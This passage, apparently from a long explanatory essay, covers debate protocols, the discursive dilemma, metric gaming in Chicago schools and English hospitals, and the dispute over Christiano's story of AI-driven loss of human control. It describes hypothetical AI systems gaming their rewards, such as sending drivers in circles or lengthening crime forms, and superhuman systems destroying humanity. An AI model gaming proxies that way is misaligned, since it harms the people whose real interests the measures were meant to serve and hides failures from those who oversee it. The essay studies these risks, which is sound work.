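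Hardly anyone can tell a 99% chance from a 97% chance, so Bob can defeat the first argument even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since an unstable argument loses whether or not its conclusion is true. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

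The proof also assumes that the original question has a yes-or-no answer with a checkable proof either way, and that the human judge answers the smallest questions correctly. The second assumption is reasonable for a question like which version of a library a program uses. For "How much should a family's home count?", we can only assume that the judge's answer is correct. The debate would then reach the conclusion that follows from her values, but it couldn't show that those values are right for the city.

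### When the parts and the whole disagree

A city would probably want more than one judge. Suppose three judges agree that the housing plan would leave the city better off only if the flats lower rents (P) and the city can afford them (Q).

| | P: lower rents | Q: affordable | P and Q: better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ella | Yes | No | No |
| Finn | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

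Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q". This is called the discursive dilemma. The city builds the flats if it votes on the parts and works out the verdict from those votes, but not if it votes on the verdict directly.

No voting rule avoids the problem completely. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, for connected questions like these, no rule can simultaneously handle every consistent combination of views, treat all judges alike, treat all the questions alike, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

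The city therefore has to choose which vote governs. If it votes on the parts, it has reasons that support its verdict and can consult different specialists on each part. It might also hope to learn which method is more accurate. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right about P and the same chance of being right about Q, and that all these judgements are independent. The table gives the chance that each method reaches the correct verdict.

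| What is actually true | Voting on P and Q separately | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both P and Q | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of them | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Voting on the parts is better at approving good plans, and voting on the verdict is better at rejecting bad ones. The city's choice should depend partly on whether it would be worse to lose a good plan or to build a bad one. So even choosing a rule for combining purely factual answers can involve a value judgement.

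Having judges discuss a debate to settle their disagreements didn't make people more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Among people in discussion groups, 63.0% were right after reading a debate and 62.2% were right after discussing it. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A judge in the minority gave way more than half the time, while judges in the majority hardly ever changed their answer, so the judges reached agreement without finding out who was right.

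### What people still have to decide

Splitting the question can still make the remaining decision much easier. Suppose the city's residents have established that the flats will keep 400 families in the city who would otherwise leave, and that 2,000 people will lose a field they use every week. If nothing else matters and the two effects can be added up, the plan makes the city better off only if keeping one family matters more than five people losing the field.

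A resident who thinks one family should count as much as ten users of the field will support the plan, and one who thinks a family should count as much as three will oppose it. They may never agree, but they no longer have to argue about the number of families when their disagreement is about what matters.

The calculation also shows which facts are worth checking again. If the flats would keep only 300 families in the city, the threshold rises from 5 to about 6.7. The residents who said ten and three would not change sides, but someone who said six would now oppose the plan. If enough people are close to the threshold, the city should pay for a better forecast.

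AI systems could do much of this work, such as checking the budget, criticising the forecasts and looking for risks that everyone has missed. They could also predict what weights the residents would choose, as they would under amplification. In a training run this would be far quicker than asking the residents, but the city would still have to ask them to find out whether the predictions were right. Even then, a resident who looks at the finished calculation may feel that it leaves something out, such as the fact that the field is the only place where children from two hostile estates play together. If she is right, the city needs to add a question, and it could not have discovered this by checking the existing ones.

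## Whether many measured successes push out the ends they were meant to serve

A city that has left something out of its housing calculation can add it when a resident complains. Christiano tells a story about a society in which such complaints no longer lead to corrections, and many measured successes together leave people worse off.

Measured success can affect an unmeasured end in several ways. Suppose a school starts paying its teachers for test scores, and parents want their children to become curious as well as score highly. Scores may rise while the children stay as curious as they were. This is neglect, and it still leaves the parents better off than before. Or the teachers may replace experiments and stories with drilling, which makes the children less curious. This is displacement. Teachers, parents and children may also come to care about the scores themselves and stop asking whether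 anyone is curious, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

### How a metric becomes the goal

In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes someone with rich and subtle values who enters a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them. She gradually comes to base her decisions on the simplified versions. For example, she might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps. Applicants to American law schools once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education before they could choose a school. After a magazine began ranking the schools, many applicants went to the highest-ranked one that admitted them.

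Large institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, so those numbers leave out whatever matters only in one place or to one person. Nguyen objects that someone who adopts such a number as her own goal stops fitting her values to her own life, even if the number is a decent guide for the average person.

Some changes of this kind are harmless. A woman who takes up running for her health may come to love racing against the clock, and so gain a new end. But if she keeps racing on an injured knee, faster times have replaced health as her end.

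Value capture makes Christiano's story more plausible because people who have come to care only about a measure no longer complain about what it misses. A parent who wants only high scores won't notice that her son has stopped asking questions, and she would say in a survey that she was satisfied.

### Why profit can serve people who never meet

Markets are the best evidence that many narrow, measured successes can add up to something good. A baker can check his profit without knowing anything about the welfare of society, and his customers still get bread.

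Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave general proofs of the relevant result, the first welfare theorem, in 1951. It has four main conditions:

- Everything that affects anyone's welfare has an owner and a price.
- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- People know what they are buying.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

If these hold and supply matches demand, no rearrangement of goods and work could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient.

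The proof is short. Suppose some rearrangement would make Amy better off and nobody worse off.

1. Amy's new goods must cost more than she had to spend, because otherwise she would have bought them already.
2. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least what they had to spend. If they cost less, those people could have bought them and used the change to get something better still.
3. All the new goods together therefore cost more than everyone's income combined.
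4. But everyone's combined income equals the value of all that the economy owns and produces, and firms already choose the most valuable production they can manage at those prices. The rearrangement is impossible.

Markets are a counterexample to the idea that combining separately checked parts always loses something. Nobody measures the whole, and each person checks only their own purchases or profits. Producers learn from prices how much other people want a thing, much as a contract between software components specifies what one must provide to the next.

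The theorem guarantees only Pareto efficiency, and an economy in which one man owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient. It also takes people's wants as given, so value capture would not count as a failure. The abuses that Christiano predicts all break the theorem's conditions. A company that manipulates its customers exploits their ignorance of what they are buying, and one that steals violates property rights. Profit is a good proxy for service only while courts, regulators and competitors keep those conditions roughly true.

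### When fixing one part makes the whole worse

The most familiar failure of the conditions is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the trade, such as smoke from a factory. Repairing such failures one at a time doesn't always bring a society closer to the ideal. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy, and meeting one more of them can make the outcome worse.

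Suppose a cement works is the only seller in its region. It could sell 100 tonnes a day at a price of $0, and each $1 increase in the price reduces daily sales by one tonne. Each tonne costs $20 to make and causes $40 of smoke damage to the neighbours. The monopolist makes the most profit by selling 40 tonnes a day at $60 a tonne. If the government breaks up the monopoly, competition drives the price down to $20 and sales rise to 80 tonnes a day.

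| | Daily gain to buyers and sellers | Daily smoke damage | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | $2,400 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Competition | $3,200 | $3,200 | $0 |

A competition authority would count the two-thirds fall in price as a success. But the monopolist had happened to limit pollution by restricting sales, and the extra smoke has now cancelled the whole net benefit of making cement.

The theorem shows that success at one part is weak evidence about the whole until somebody has looked at how the parts affect one another. It doesn't show that reforms usually backfire. Many industries cause little pollution, and breaking up a monopoly in one of them helps.

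### A teacher with two tasks

Inside an organisation, unmeasured work often has no price at all. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this case in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their employer can pay a bonus for measured work, and the worker decides how to divide her effort. With two tasks, of which only one is measurable, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

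B₁ is what a little more measured work is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much doing one task makes the other more tiring. The denominator covers an older problem, which is that the bonus should be smaller the more the worker dislikes risk (r) and the noisier the measure is (σ²).

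The new term is B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, possibly to zero even when the measure is perfect. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus grows.

A simplified example, without risk or noise, shows how much this matters. A teacher spends *a* hours a day on test practice and *b* hours on projects. She gets 3 units of satisfaction from each hour, but tiredness reduces her total by ½*a*² + ½*b*² + ½*ab*. Her pupils need both kinds of teaching, so their benefit is *a* × *b*.

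| Bonus per hour of test practice | Test practice | Projects | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 4 |
| 3 | 6 hours | None | 0 |

A small bonus helps her pupils, but a large one is disastrous for them. The result changes if test practice makes the projects *easier* to teach, as learning to read makes most other lessons easier. Suppose the last term in her tiredness becomes −½*ab*, and her satisfaction is 1 unit an hour, so that she again starts with two hours of each. A bonus of 3 then leads her to do six hours of practice and four of projects, and the pupils' benefit rises to 24. Whether a strong reward for measured work hurts unmeasured work therefore depends on how the two are related, which cannot be learned from the measure alone.

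A plain salary works in this model only because the teacher does some good work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs, so that some people do measured work for strong rewards while others do unmeasured work for a salary. This protects the unmeasured work as long as the employer doesn't cut its budget to pay for the measured work.

### School tests in Chicago

Chicago's public schools introduced strong rewards and penalties in 1996–97. Pupils in three grades had to pass mathematics and reading tests to move up, and the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob found that scores rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations relative to earlier trends, a large gain for a school reform. Other large Midwestern cities saw no such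 rise.

However, younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that had no consequences for them. Jacob found that the gains came largely from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from pupils trying harder on it. Schools also placed more children in special education, held some back early, and shifted effort away from science and social studies. In another study of the same schools, Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

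In mathematics and reading, the younger pupils' broader skills seem to have been neglected rather than displaced. Test scores rose, and the broader skills stayed about where they would have been anyway. The shift away from science looks more like displacement, since pupils can't do experiments during the time they spend on test practice.

Testing can also produce real learning. Thomas Dee and Jacob (2011) studied No Child Left Behind, the law that extended this kind of accountability to the whole country. They found that by 2007 it had raised nine- and ten-year-olds' mathematics scores on a national test by about 0.23 standard deviations. Schools faced no penalties for results on that test, so coaching for it probably doesn't explain the gain. They found no comparable gain in reading.

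### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 to 2005 the British government rated English health-service organisations from zero to three stars, mostly on whether they met targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

The reported gains were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments. Some ambulance services had reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. After the eight-minute target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

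Some of this was false. In about a third of ambulance services, staff had "corrected" response times to bring them below eight minutes. Hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left the emergency department within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour clock started only when they came in.

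The worst case Bevan and Hood describe was at an eye clinic. It met its target for seeing new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's own incident records linked these delays to 25 patients losing their sight over two years. Meeting the target displaced follow-up care because new and returning patients needed the same doctors' time.

Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) tested how typical such harm was by comparing England with Scotland, which had no equivalent regime. They found that the English targets shortened waits without an apparent decline in the other aspects of care they examined. Their data could not cover everything that matters to a patient, but they make it unlikely that the improvement was entirely fake or that achieving it caused widespread harm elsewhere.

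Bevan and Hood recommended making managers less certain about exactly what inspectors would measure and when, and having more inspectors visit in person, rather than abandoning targets. In both countries, people outside the incentive scheme discovered the problems by giving children a different test or asking patients how long they had waited. The part of Christiano's story that most needs defending is therefore his prediction that such corrections will stop working.

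### The dispute over Christiano's story

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this worse. He said that people and organisations already pursue what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely failure of current machine learning, which mostly tries many things and does more of what works. He did not think every possible AI would have this limitation. Another commenter, Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the story described something that had been going on for years.

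*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (grue_slinky, LessWrong, 2019) argues that people usually notice when a new tool gives absurd answers. The mathematician George Dantzig invented an optimisation method in the 1940s. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the options, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

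Dantzig could read the plan before he ate anything, and he knew what counted as a meal. The comparison is weaker for a system that acts without waiting for approval, or whose mistakes take ten years to show. It is also weaker for an economy run mostly by AI systems, which is the situation Christiano had in mind.

Another question in the critique was why the difference between easy and hard measurement should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for enormous datasets. This was a fair question in 2019, but it has less force now that developers train models with verifiable rewards, which depend on easy measurement.

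In Donald Hobson's comments, the outcome depends heavily on how strong the optimisation is. In 2019 he imagined systems only slightly better than those of the time. One, rewarded for reducing traffic jams, might send drivers round in circles so that they never counted as stationary. Another might lower reported crime by making the report forms longer. He expected people to notice and patch each trick, and the result to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism. In 2020 he considered vastly superhuman systems pursuing the same kind of goals, and concluded that almost any of those goals would lead the system to destroy humanity.

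In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Sam Clarke asked what would stop people from correcting the proxies once they saw the damage. He proposed five mechanisms and looked for historical examples of each.

| What blocks correction | One of Clarke's examples |
|---|---|
| Anyone who gives up the proxy falls behind competitors | Farmers outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers, although farming may have made people less healthy |
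| People who profit from the proxy lobby to keep it | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010 |
| It is genuinely unclear whether things are going badly | Trade with the British at first made the Māori of New Zealand richer |
| Society depends on the system and has lost the old skills | Farming communities had grown too large to go back to hunting |
| Whoever has gained power resists giving it back | British settlers later broke agreements, confiscated Māori land and fought wars to keep control |

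Clarke called this evidence far from decisive and suggested looking for cases in which the mechanisms failed. The protection of the ozone layer is one. Chemical companies profited from the gases that were destroying it, the early science was uncertain, and every country had a reason to let others act first. Governments still agreed in 1987 to limit the gases and later phased most of them out. It helped that substitutes were available and that scientists could measure the damage directly, neither of which is certain for a slow decline in how well people live.

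Clarke also pointed out that nobody had settled how bad the final state would be. He listed possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's. He thought Christiano probably meant a future that is better than the present but in which people have only a small share of the influence. If so, people in Christiano's story lose control and miss a great opportunity, but their lives don't necessarily get worse.

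Carl Shulman doubted that society would stay in this intermediate condition. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI systems will use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage, while people who have lost the power to do that will go on to lose nearly everything. Rohin Shah expected AI to strengthen human reasoning enough for people to keep up. Christiano said his own median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

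### If the economy no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a different reason to expect correction to fail. People keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with their interests by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems have also served people because they depended on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. States built schools partly because they needed educated workers, and they extended political rights partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers.

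If AI systems do most of the work, people lose wages and have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These losses reinforce each other, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public attitudes that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner wanted, and that nobody has a plausible concrete plan to prevent it.

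The first welfare theorem would still be true in such an economy. An efficient market responds to what people can pay for, so it can do almost nothing for someone without an income. Profit would no longer measure how well businesses serve most of the population, even though nobody had cheated or changed the accounting rules.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the milder, relative case, people remain comfortable, perhaps through public payments, but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the extreme, absolute case, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Only the absolute case is clearly displacement, if displacement means that people's lives get worse. Kulveit had been more hopeful in a 2019 comment on Christiano's post, where he suggested that human values might be a complex combination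 of easily measured goals and models of the world. In that case, well-built proxies could represent what people care about.

People's political influence depends less on their economic usefulness than the argument suggests. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy, though many other oil states are dictatorships. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its pensioners live among millions of workers whom the state still needs. These cases show that people can keep their political rights for some time after their work is no longer needed, but not that those rights would survive if almost nobody's work were needed.

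*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did half the work, disempowerment might stall as well.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something much closer to the spread of electricity or the internet. They don't deny that this would transform society, but they argue that it will take decades, because a new method has to become a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. In slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. The finding that AI greatly increased coding activity but had much less effect on software releases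 fits this view.

They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. According to Aalborg University's summary for its students, the essay holds that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. One of the essay's examples is a product that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in its maker's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In this case a proxy failed after hospitals had begun to rely on it, and outside researchers found the failure.

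Scott Alexander and co-writers replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are already adopting AI far faster than this account allows. A year after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *ai is not normal technology* (2026) made some of the same points with newer evidence. It also suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

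Both sides tend to overestimate how much the speed of adoption settles. Kulveit and colleagues made their argument for gradual progress, so decades of warning don't refute it. Clarke cites climate change as a slow problem that people still failed to act on in time. A slow transition helps if people use the time to correct what goes wrong, and they may survive a fast one if they also make corrections faster.

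### What turns neglect into displacement

The harm depends partly on how fast institutions find ways to raise their scores at the public's expense and how fast people stop them. Suppose the institutions in a country find four such ways a year, and people take an average of six months to notice and stop each one. About two will be in use at any time (4 × ½). If AI lets the institutions find them ten times as fast and the delay stays the same, about 20 will be in use. If auditors with similar AI systems cut the delay to 18 days, the number falls back to about two. Christiano expects the delay to grow, because corrections will come to depend on easily measured goals. Shulman and Shah expect AI to shorten it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the institutions to change slowly enough for people to keep up.

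Rewarding one thing and leaving another out is enough for the second to be neglected. Christiano's story, in which such neglect leads to lasting displacement across a society, depends on three further premises.

Measured successes push out the ends they were meant to serve only if the optimisation is strong. The teacher with a small bonus did more test practice but still taught projects, and her pupils benefited. Verifiable rewards can make strong optimisation easier, because their checks take so little effort to repeat.

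Measured successes push out an unmeasured end only if the two also compete for the same resources, as new and returning patients did at the eye clinic. Where measured success supports the unmeasured end, as reading supports other subjects, stronger optimisation can help both. Even where they compete, the result is worse than the starting point only if there was enough to lose, as Neth's conditions require.

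Finally, measured successes push out the ends they were meant to serve only if correction also weakens. The English health service had both strong incentives and shared resources, yet people there still shortened waits, and investigators exposed much of the gaming. Value capture would weaken correction by changing what people complain about. Clarke's mechanisms would make complaints harder to act on, and the loss of economic power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make them easier to ignore.

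This last premise has the least direct evidence, since most of the human cases come from societies that could still investigate and change their rules. It would become more convincing if people were taking longer and longer to stop abuses they had already discovered, or if institutions increasingly used the same scores to judge both their work and their attempts to fix it.
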